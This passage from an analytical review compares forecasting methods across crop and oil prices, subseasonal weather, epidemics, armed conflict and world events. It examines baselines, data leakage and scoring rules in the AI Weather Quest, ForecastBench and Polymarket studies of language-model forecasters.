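| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.99 |
| Chronos | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 2.77 |
| Moirai-2 | 0.68 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 2.90 |
| No-change forecast | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 3.19 |
| Seasonal no-change | 1.05 | 1.95 | 2.99 | 2.11 |

Wang and Zhang emphasize the best model for each crop. Time-MoE beat the USDA by 55% on wheat and 18.5% on corn, and TimesFM beat it by 7% on soybeans. But they picked each crop's best model using the same seven years they used to measure its advantage. If each of 17 methods had an independent 10% chance of beating the USDA by luck, at least one would do so 83% of the time. The methods' errors are correlated, so the real chance is lower, but picking the winner afterward still biases the comparison toward the models.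 Using Time-MoE for all four crops would have been about as accurate as the USDA's forecasts, with a geometric mean relative error of 0.98, while the other four pretrained models would have been less accurate, at 1.17 to 1.28.

Wheat accounts for most of the apparent success. For that crop, 14 of the 17 methods beat the USDA, including the no-change forecast, whose error was 27% lower than the USDA's. Even DeepAR, a neural network that ranked 16th in the monthly tests, did slightly better than the USDA, whose wheat forecasts were evidently poor in these years. Time-MoE's result is some evidence of skill because its error was also 38% lower than the no-change forecast's. Its lead over the USDA totals about $4.60 a bushel over the seven years, but one or two bad years for the USDA could account for most of that.

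Wang and Zhang think the USDA's method fails mainly because it assumes that the gap between farm and futures prices will stay near its past average. Results from Haag and colleagues suggest another possible cause, since wheat futures usually predicted prices less accurately than a no-change forecast at three and six months.

For corn and soybeans, no model beat the USDA's forecasts by a statistically significant margin, and most of the pretrained models did worse than the USDA. For cotton, the seasonal no-change forecast had the smallest error of the 17 methods, but that error was more than twice the USDA's. A neural network trained from scratch was a close second.

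The comparison also covers only seven years. Wang and Zhang had USDA forecasts for corn, soybeans and wheat from 2009, which would have given up to 16 years, but they used the shorter period so that all four crops would cover the same years. For cotton, their main text starts the comparison in 2017 and their appendix in 2019. The forecasts also had slightly different cut-off dates. The USDA's came from the second-to-last weekly update before the marketing year, while the models used monthly prices up to its start. The models therefore had slightly more recent price information, although the USDA could also draw on the futures market.

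### Simulated prices and possible leakage

Most of the crop test years came before the developers finished training the pretrained models. Wang and Zhang estimate that the training data ended around mid-2023 for Chronos and TimesFM 2.5, and between mid-2024 and late 2024 for the other three. None of the developers lists the USDA prices among the training data, but many public archives include farm prices, so the models may have trained on the USDA prices or on closely related series.

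To check for this, Wang and Zhang generated 400 artificial price series, 100 for each crop, by combining a smooth trend, a seasonal cycle and random noise. No model could have seen them before. Chronos-2, Moirai-2 and TimesFM 2.5 took the first three places. Time-MoE, the best model on the real prices, came seventh of 17, behind exponential smoothing and seasonal ARIMA. Its mean absolute error was 19% higher than that of exponential smoothing and 7% lower than that of the no-change forecast.

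Time-MoE's drop from first on real prices to seventh on the artificial series would be expected if leakage had helped it on real prices, but the simulation cannot establish that. The artificial series behave differently from real crop prices. Exponential smoothing ranked fourth on the artificial series and twelfth on real prices, while the no-change forecast ranked eleventh and sixth, respectively. The artificial series have a smooth trend and a regular cycle, which exponential smoothing can follow. A method's rank on them is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on real prices, and the strong results of the other pretrained models do not rule out leakage either. Time-MoE has only about one test year for each crop after the end of its training, which is too little data to settle the question.

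Time-MoE's average error was smaller on the artificial series (7.5%) than on the real crops (12.9%), but so was its advantage over the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast was off by 14.4% on the real crops and 7.9% on the artificial series, so Time-MoE's error was 10% lower than the baseline's on the real crops and 5% lower on the artificial series.

### The tails of the oil price

The size of oil price moves is easier to forecast than their direction, as with share prices. Baumeister, Clark and Huber (2026), in *Fueling Inflation Risks*, tested this for the real price of Brent from January 2020 to February 2026. They forecast the 5% and 95% quantiles, which mark the lower and upper tails, and scored the forecasts with the pinball loss.

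The table gives the loss of each of three models relative to that of the no-change forecast. The most flexible model combines a linear part with a sum of 250 small decision trees, which allow, for example, a fall in oil stocks to raise prices more when stocks are already low. The second is a linear vector autoregression on the same data, which include oil stocks, fuel consumption and drilling activity. The third is a random walk. In all three, the size of typical price movements can change over time.

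| Quantile and model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, trees plus linear | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 5%, linear | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 5%, random walk with changing volatility | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 95%, trees plus linear | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 95%, linear | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 95%, random walk with changing volatility | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

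A year ahead, the tree-based and linear models reduced the loss by 40% to 54% relative to the no-change forecast. These gains are statistically significant at the 1% level, as are the models' gains on the lower tail at six months. The two models performed almost equally at those horizons, so the trees added almost nothing to the linear model's accuracy. Changing volatility explains part of the gain, because the random walk that allows for it also beat the no-change forecast a year ahead.

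The trees seem to help most with the upper tail one month ahead, where their loss was 0.65 times the baseline's and the linear model's was 0.92 times. Neither ratio differs significantly from 1, and the random walk with changing volatility reached 0.73 without trees or economic data. If the baseline carries forward a monthly average, as is usual in studies of the real oil price, some of the one-month gain may come from the average being a weaker baseline than the last daily price. This choice matters much less a year ahead.

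The test covers only 74 months, which include the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its twelve-month forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to about six separate years. An earlier study by Baumeister and two co-authors found that the tree-based model's tail forecasts were accurate for 1992 to 2019, which makes it less likely that the recent results are due to luck.

Baumeister and colleagues then used the tree-based model to study the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Using only data available in February, they assumed that oil stocks would fall to a record low by the end of June and stay there for a year. Under that assumption, the model gave a 28% chance that the real Brent price would be above $200 a barrel at the end of 2027. Its median for October 2026 was $140, while the actual price was $125. Baumeister and colleagues describe this as a worst-case scenario, not a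 forecast, so the October gap is not a fair test of the model. The tail scores come from forecasts with no assumed path for stocks, so they are only indirect evidence for the 28% figure.

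## Weather, epidemics and armed conflict

A weather forecast has no effect on what it predicts, unlike a price forecast, which traders can act on. Epidemics and wars fall in between, because people respond to them and sometimes to forecasts of them. In public contests on all three subjects, teams submit forecasts before the outcome is known, and the organisers compare them with a baseline built from past records. In the weather contest, fewer than half of the ranked teams beat the baseline in the first two seasons. About two-thirds of the models of COVID-19 deaths beat a "same as last week" forecast. In a 2020 contest on armed conflict, a no-change forecast beat every entry.

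### Climatology and the AI Weather Quest

National weather services rely on physics-based models, which calculate how the atmosphere will change from its observed state. The services run each model many times from slightly different starting points and use the resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, to estimate probabilities. After about two weeks, the starting state provides little information about the weather. The AI Weather Quest tests forecasts beyond that limit, for days 19 to 25 and 26 to 32. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading physics-based models, organises the competition.

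The baseline is climatology, the usual range of weather for the place and date. As ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains, the organisers take the same week in each of the past 20 years, add the weeks that begin two and four days earlier and later, and sort the 100 values into fifths. Climatology gives each fifth a probability of 20%. Every week, teams submit their own probabilities for temperature and rainfall over land and for air pressure everywhere. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) turns the M6 forecasting score, the RPS, into a skill score:

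RPSS = 1 − (RPS of the forecast ÷ RPS of climatology)

The organisers add up both scores over all places and weeks, weighting by area. An RPSS of 0.06 means an error 6% lower than that of climatology. On the same scale, the best M6 team scored 0.02.

Climatology is a weak baseline for temperature in a warming climate. Suppose temperatures in the warmest fifth of the historical record now occur 30% of the time, those in the two coldest fifths 15% each, and those in the other two 20% each. A forecaster who gives those same probabilities every week would have a ranked probability skill score (RPSS) of 0.04 without knowing anything about the coming month. Physics-based models are therefore a better baseline, and the leaderboards include six of them and their average.

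### Results by season

In autumn 2025, 35 teams took part in the AI Weather Quest, and 13 qualified for the overall ranking by making every required forecast in all 13 weeks (ECMWF, *SON Awards Webinar*, 2025). Talib, Loegel and colleagues report in *The AI Weather Quest* (2026) that five models beat climatology at both lead times. In winter, 37 teams took part, 18 qualified and 7 beat climatology (ECMWF, *DJF Awards Webinar*, 2026). MicroEnsemble, a team led by Microsoft, won both seasons. The top scorers who presented after the spring season were CMAandFDU (a Chinese team that came second in autumn), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42, according to ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page. By the end of the first year, more than 45 teams had competed.

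The number of models that beat climatology grew over the year, but most of the growth came from new entrants, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026). Among models that took part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive scores stayed fairly stable. ECMWF had earlier taken the growth as a sign that teams were improving their models.

### Learned correction of physics-based forecasts

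MicroEnsemble did not replace the physics-based model. It corrected ECMWF's forecasts with two learned methods and combined the results. One method is a neural network that adjusts all the members of the ensemble together. The other, probabilistic bias correction, works in four steps, which Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, describe:

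1. Convert the ensemble into a probability for each fifth of the climatological range.
2. Adjust these probabilities for the model's past errors at that place and time of year.
3. Separately, blend the original probabilities with recent observations and climatology.
4. Average the two corrected forecasts, after making sure that each is a valid set of probabilities.

In autumn the combined forecast ranked first for every variable and lead time, ahead of the other teams, the physics-based models of six weather centres and the average of those models. *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that using machine learning to correct physics-based forecasts gave the highest skill in the first season. Two co-authors of the winning team's paper are ECMWF employees who work on the contest or on ECMWF's own entry, but the scoring code is public and the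 teams submitted their forecasts in advance.

The gain from learning depends on the baseline. On 2024 temperatures for days 19 to 25, the neural network had a skill score of 0.19, compared with −0.08 for the raw ECMWF forecast. But weather centres already correct their forecasts by comparing them with the same model's forecasts for past years. Over 2016 to 2024, that routine correction gave temperature scores of 0.07 to 0.10. Probabilistic bias correction raised them by 26% to 37%, a gain of 0.02 to 0.04 that lowered the error by 2% to 4%.

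For rainfall, the routine correction removed most of the raw forecasts' skill, lowering their score from about 0.02 to close to zero. The learned correction scored about three times as much as the raw forecasts. The contest's leaderboard uses the routinely corrected forecasts as its benchmark, so learned models had an easier benchmark to beat for rainfall than for temperature. Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, report that the gains over physics-based models are clearest for rainfall, but part of that advantage probably comes from the weak benchmark.

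The runner-up at three weeks in winter supports this reading. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, who competed as LP, used a method with no training. It took a weighted average of two sets of probabilities. The first came from ECMWF's forecasts in the usual way. For the second, Peng subtracted ECMWF's average error over the previous three or four weeks from its temperature and pressure forecasts, and used observed records instead of past forecasts to define the fifths. The rainfall part took fewer than 100 extra lines of code, according to ECMWF (2026). The table gives the winter RPSS.

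| Variable | LP, days 19–25 | ECMWF physics-based model, days 19–25 | LP, days 26–32 | ECMWF physics-based model, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

MicroEnsemble still did better overall than LP, and over the two seasons it was the only team to beat ECMWF's corrected model significantly for every variable and lead time.

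### Models without physics

About half of the models that qualified for the overall ranking in the first two seasons used no physics-based forecasts. The best of them came from ECMWF's team. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the team's entries, a neural network with about 230 million parameters that takes the state of the atmosphere on two successive days and predicts the change over the next day. It repeats this step about 30 times to reach the end of the fourth week. Over 29 weeks of live forecasts, it scored slightly higher on average than ECMWF's physics-based model, but the difference was within the margin of error. The physics-based model was better for temperature, the two were level for pressure, and the network was significantly better for rainfall at three weeks.

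Matching the physics-based model with less energy is still useful. A closely related version uses about 200 times less energy per forecast, though at a much coarser resolution, and ECMWF now runs it experimentally in real time. Learned models can also fail badly outside the range they were designed for. Fahamu, a Kenyan team, ran an open ECMWF network built for forecasts of up to about two weeks. The network's weekly rainfall scores in autumn were between −1.0 and −1.5, which means its error was at least twice climatology's.

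Learned models have a stronger record at shorter range. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that ECMWF put its first learned model into daily operation in February 2025 and a learned ensemble in July 2025. Learned models now often beat physics-based models on average scores.

Several studies have found physics-based models better at forecasting extremes, especially records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute many of these results to the use of single-number forecasts in the comparisons. A network trained on squared error forecasts the mean, so it will seldom forecast a record even when it has estimated the risk correctly. Wessel and colleagues instead compared probability forecasts of extreme heat over land. Learned ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every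 region and at every lead time tested, and missed fewer records. The study covers only heat, so it does not settle the question for storms or extreme rain.

### Epidemics: the same as last week

Climatology is of little use for a new disease. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which academic researchers ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from April 2020, used a no-change forecast as its baseline. The median was the latest weekly count, and the intervals came from the size of past weekly changes. Teams submitted quantiles for one to four weeks ahead. The Hub scored them with the weighted interval score, which is in effect the pinball loss averaged over the quantiles.

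*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 27 models of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Two-thirds beat the baseline. The hub's ensemble, which for most of the period took the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile, was the most consistently accurate. The entries included simulations of infection as well as statistical and machine-learning models, so the two-thirds figure is not specific to learned models.

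Recent case counts help to predict deaths, which follow infections by several weeks, but there is no such early signal for cases. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) studied 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline overall, but accuracy was worst when cases were changing fast. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes.

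Turning points are hard for a model that projects recent growth, because one large miss at the peak can cancel its gains over the no-change forecast from the whole rise. Suppose weekly cases run 100, 200, 400 and then 300. A model that projects the doubling forecasts the 400 exactly, while the no-change forecast misses by 200. A week later, the model forecasts 800 and misses by 500, while the no-change forecast misses by 100.

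Influenza models did less well at first. FluSight, the equivalent contest for influenza, switched to forecasting hospital admissions, a measure with a short history. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) evaluated the first two seasons of these forecasts in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. Only 6 of 23 models beat the no-change baseline in the first season, but 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble, which combined the models' forecasts, ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, but nobody could have known in advance which models would beat it.

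### Armed conflict: the VIEWS challenge

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a research project based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In 2020, it asked teams to forecast how monthly deaths in African conflicts involving a government would change between October 2020 and March 2021. The target was the change in logarithms, ln(y(T+h) + 1) − ln(y(T) + 1), which is zero when monthly deaths stay the same.

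A combination of the entries beat the average individual entry, as Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) report in *United they stand*. But Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction augmentation in the evaluation of armed conflict predictions*, point out that a forecast of no change beat every entry on the contest's new score. They blame much of this on the score, which added a penalty for forecasting the wrong direction:

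score = |y − F| + |F| if F has the wrong sign

Suppose deaths will rise by 1 on the log scale with probability p and otherwise fall by 1. Forecasting no change always scores 1. Forecasting a rise of F, between 0 and 1, scores on average

p·(1 − F) + (1 − p)·(1 + 2F) = 1 + F·(2 − 3p)

Lower scores are better, so forecasting a rise improves the expected score only if p, the probability of a rise, is above two-thirds. A forecaster who is 60% sure of an escalation scores better by reporting no change, even though that forecast is useless as a warning. The 2020 result therefore shows how hard it was to win on that score, but it is weaker evidence that the entries contained no information.

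Entrants in the 2023/24 challenge had to forecast full probability distributions of monthly deaths, with July 2024 to June 2025 as the live test year. One baseline draws from the same country's last twelve monthly totals. This short-window version of climatology is hard to beat on average. For a country that has been at peace for a year, it puts all the probability on zero deaths, which is exactly right in every month that peace continues. For a country in a steady war, its forecast is close to the usual death toll, with a realistic spread. An entry can improve on it much only in the few countries where violence starts, stops or changes sharply, and those are the hardest cases to predict.

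### Data, stability and human reactions

These contests use different baselines and scores, so their percentage gains are not comparable, but much of the contrast between them is consistent with differences in the amount of available data. Schloer and colleagues trained their network on 41 years of global weather at six-hour intervals, about 60,000 snapshots. That is ample for learning how the atmosphere changes from one day to the next, which helps explain why learned models do so well at short range. Skill at three or four weeks depends partly on slow patterns that occur only a few times a year. Schloer and colleagues' five-year test period contained just four sudden warmings of the upper atmosphere, one of the main sources of skill at that range. The physics-based model does not have to learn such events from examples, which may explain why the best entries started from its forecasts.

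The stability of the process also matters. Weather follows the same physical laws in the training and test periods, and the climate changes slowly. During the pandemic, new variants and vaccines changed the relationship between past and future cases within months. Wars can start or stop because of a single decision, and past death tolls may contain no sign of it.

People also react to forecasts. If a forecast of rising infections persuades enough of them to stay at home, the rise may not happen, and the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Armed groups try to hide their plans from anyone who might predict them. Neither contest measured the size of these effects, which are hard to separate from the effects of having little data. Language models now forecast political and military events too, and their developers face the same problems of rare outcomes and people who react to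 forecasts or hide their plans.

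## World events: language models, market prices and expert forecasters

Language models can forecast events that have no long series of past values, such as whether a government will fall by June. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters in two public contests. They have done less well against prediction market prices. On the best-known leaderboard, three-quarters of the entries scored no better than copying an old price, and there is little evidence that any of them reliably beats the current price.

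### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model learns from text up to some date, its training cutoff, and has no information about later events unless someone supplies the news. Developers therefore build software around the model, often called a scaffold. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs simple bots of this kind in its contests. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes how they work:

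1. A search service collects recent news about the question.
2. The program gives the language model the question, the rules for deciding the outcome, the news and the date.
3. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. It then gives a probability. Its instructions include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which amounts to starting from a no-change forecast.
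4. The program repeats step 3 five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

Suppose the five answers are 52%, 60%, 61%, 64% and 85%. Their median is 61%, so the stray 85% has little effect. Combining drafts doesn't help if the search missed an important story, because all five will then be wrong. Many developers therefore combine several models and several search services. Cassi AI's system breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for each, filters the results by relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final number, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

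Some developers also correct forecasts that are regularly too timid or too bold. They fit two numbers, a and b, to questions whose outcomes they already have, and adjust each new probability p to p′:

ln(p′/(1−p′)) = a + b·ln(p/(1−p))

With a = 0 and b = 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%.

A good scaffold now matters more than it used to. Spring 2026 was the first season in which none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten, and the best of them came 18th of 173.

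### What a forecast should beat

The simplest baseline is the base rate. About 67% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring contest resolved No. A forecaster who gave each one a 33% chance of Yes would have had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

The market price is a stronger baseline. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 36 cents, traders as a group put the probability at about 36%. If markets are efficient, this price should be hard to beat. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased. Matching how often events happen is a modest test, because a constant base-rate forecast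 also does so.

A fair comparison between a model and a market uses a price from before the model's training cutoff, because later prices can reflect news the model never had. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore uses the last price before each model's cutoff. When nobody had bet by then, it uses the opening value set by the market's creator (50% by default), which does not reflect any trading.

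The last baseline is skilled people, usually superforecasters, whom researchers select for consistently accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. A group's median is normally more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so a fair comparison is between a group of models and a group of people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* objected that the institute had compared single models with the median of a crowd. This objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

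### Why tests on past events leak

The cleanest test is to ask about future events, wait, and score the answers. That can take months or years, so researchers often ask about past events and try to hide the outcomes from the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this fails.

A language model's weights may already contain the outcome of the event it is asked to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes this from leakage through the input data, because cleaning the data set cannot remove it. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses the example of a model that is given a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve. If its training text includes commentary from 2022, the model can recall that inflation rose and doesn't need to infer it from the statement.

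Testing only on events after a model's stated training cutoff helps exclude outcomes that were in its training data, but the stated date is unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a Biden–Xi meeting in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only events after the model's release.

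Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September 2024. The search returned a page dated January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles on American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

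The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a sensible question in 2021, but a forecaster who gets it in a test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the researchers already have an answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer in this way. If a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 answers a tenth of the questions perfectly by deduction, the score falls to 0.18, a 10% improvement that involves no forecasting skill.

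Some researchers write forecasting questions after the events, from news reports. The news mostly covers things that happened, and questions based on it can be oddly specific, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one set of questions written this way, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

Forecasting contests, including live ones, also reward gambling, as M6 did. Suppose 40 questions all depend on an election that each side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes one winner scores either 0 or 1 on all 40. The average, 0.5, is twice as bad, but the forecaster has an even chance of a perfect score.

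### The base rate: 3,000 Polymarket questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market. Each model received only the question, without search or the market price. The table covers questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward. The skill score compares each model with the base rate.

| Model | Stated training cutoff | Model's Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Skill score |
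|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

All four Claude models beat the base rate significantly, by 0.024 to 0.033, a gain Li and colleagues call practically marginal. It is larger than the 2% by which the best M6 team beat its baseline, and the models had no news to work with. The baseline was also slightly too strong, because it used the share of Yes outcomes in the test questions themselves.

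The test period guards against leakage less well than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues started it at the earliest Claude cutoff, but the other three Claude models have later cutoffs, so their training text may cover some of the outcomes. The paper also lists a cutoff for Sonnet 4.6 that is a month after the model's release, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. Leakage probably did not affect the result much, since Opus 4.1, the only Claude model whose stated cutoff precedes the whole period, had the best score.

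Newer and larger Claude models did no better than older and smaller ones, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1. All six models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the study cannot show whether forecasts from those newer systems would have added anything to Polymarket's prices.

### ForecastBench and the 2024 panel

ForecastBench avoids most kinds of leakage by asking about events that have not yet happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, and Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its design. Half the questions are now dataset questions and half are market questions. Dataset questions follow templates based on public data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and each asks for forecasts at up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and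 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and each asks for one probability. The organisers build each question set ten days before forecasts are due and show entrants the market price from that day.

In July 2024, the organisers gave 200 questions to members of the public and to superforecasters. The superforecasters' median was significantly more accurate than the best language model (p < 0.001). The best models only roughly matched the public's median, even when they had news searches and the crowd's forecasts. On the 57 market questions from that round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day their forecasts were due.

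AI systems now answer different questions than the 2024 panel did, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. For each market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.12 therefore ranks above one who scores 0.06 where the market scored 0.05.

### The parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The leader, Cassi's system, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, compared with 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

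These p-values do not prove equal accuracy. The institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap heavily and that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being more accurate. It also warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, and that scores may change as more questions resolve.

The evidence is stronger for dataset questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only these questions. Early rankings can reverse, however. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had dropped below them by mid-April.

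The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the extrapolation with a direct comparison. It had apparently not published any results by early December.

### The score for copying the price

An entrant who sees the market price can submit it unchanged. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what score that would earn. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and the benchmark's public scoring code. The published score, called the Brier Index, is

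Brier Index = 100 · (1 − √(D + C))

where D is the forecaster's average squared error minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average squared error over all questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. Copying the price on the day forecasts are due gives D = 0 and an index of 72.3. Entrants cannot copy that price from the prompt, because the price there is ten days older. On questions where both prices are available, the older one has a squared error 0.0076 higher, so copying it gives

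100 · (1 − √(0.0076 + 0.0769)) = 70.9

| Forecast on market questions | D | D + C | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.173 | 0.250 | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 0.158 | 0.235 | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models with the price | 0.025 | 0.102 | 68.1 |
| Copy the price shown | 0.008 | 0.085 | 70.9 |
| Copy the price on the due date | 0 | 0.077 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 0.060 | 75.6 |
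| Cassi's system | −0.022 | 0.055 | 76.6 |

The published figures are consistent with the formula. Solving it for C with the superforecasters' index of 75.6 gives 0.0768, almost exactly the average in the institute's files.

Dominus then tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average could vary. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

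The test compares the 442 with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price they were shown, so it does not establish Dominus's claim that they were worse than the price shown. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 34 scored above the line for copying the newer price and 69, about a quarter, scored above the line for copying the price shown. Dominus did not test whether the gains of those 69 were significant.

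### Two near exceptions

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Cassi's squared error was 0.022 below the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 below (p = 0.017). Each difference would be significant if it were the only one tested.

Neither result is significant after correcting for all 527 entries. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Dominus used, limits the share of reported discoveries that are flukes. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, and allows slightly larger ones further down the list. Counting only the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the price would raise the first threshold to about 0.0006, but Cassi's p-value is still above that. If all 90 were exactly as good as the price, about two would appear significantly better by luck before correction, which matches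 the two observed.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values deserve some weight because others had named both forecasters before the analysis. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. The institute singled out Cassi's system for its already high score on market questions, and the August test reused many of those questions, which favors the system.

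The size of the gain is another reason for caution. If p is the best probability that anyone could give with the available information, a forecast f has an expected squared error of

p·(1 − f)² + (1 − p)·f² = p·(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The expected gain from submitting f instead of the market price q is therefore (q − p)² − (f − p)², which is at most (q − p)². For even a perfect forecaster to gain 0.022 on average, prices would typically have to be off by about 15 percentage points (√0.022). About half the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where errors that large should be rare, so prices on the other half would have to be off by about 20 points. This is possible because some of the source markets are thinly traded, but some of the measured gain is probably luck. The low end of Cassi's confidence interval is a gain of 0.0055, which would require a typical price error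 of about 7 points and is easier to believe.

The superforecasters' advantage has similar problems, since it comes from 57 questions and one day of forecasting.

### Replies from the institute and Good Judgment

The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the price on the due date because entrants to the main leaderboard have tools and can look up newer information. That is a fair standard for a system with web access. The institute had already published most of the relevant facts, including that forecasts from the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

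Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim in July in *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cited randomised research in which teams did better than individuals. It also argued that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or just collected market prices. Dominus's later analysis partly addresses that question.

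Good Judgment also thinks the questions are too easy to answer from data, citing market questions such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, makes the related complaint that ForecastBench asks about chess players' ratings and Metaculus has asked about podcast rankings. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these arguments, but its first argument is hard to dispute, and the institute's own caveats include it.

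In April, Good Judgment calculated from the published index that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). That percentage depends on C, which is included in both errors and rose by 37% between April and August as harder questions resolved. With August's C, the same absolute gap of 0.020 would make the AI system's error 33% larger. The rise in C also lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts never changed.

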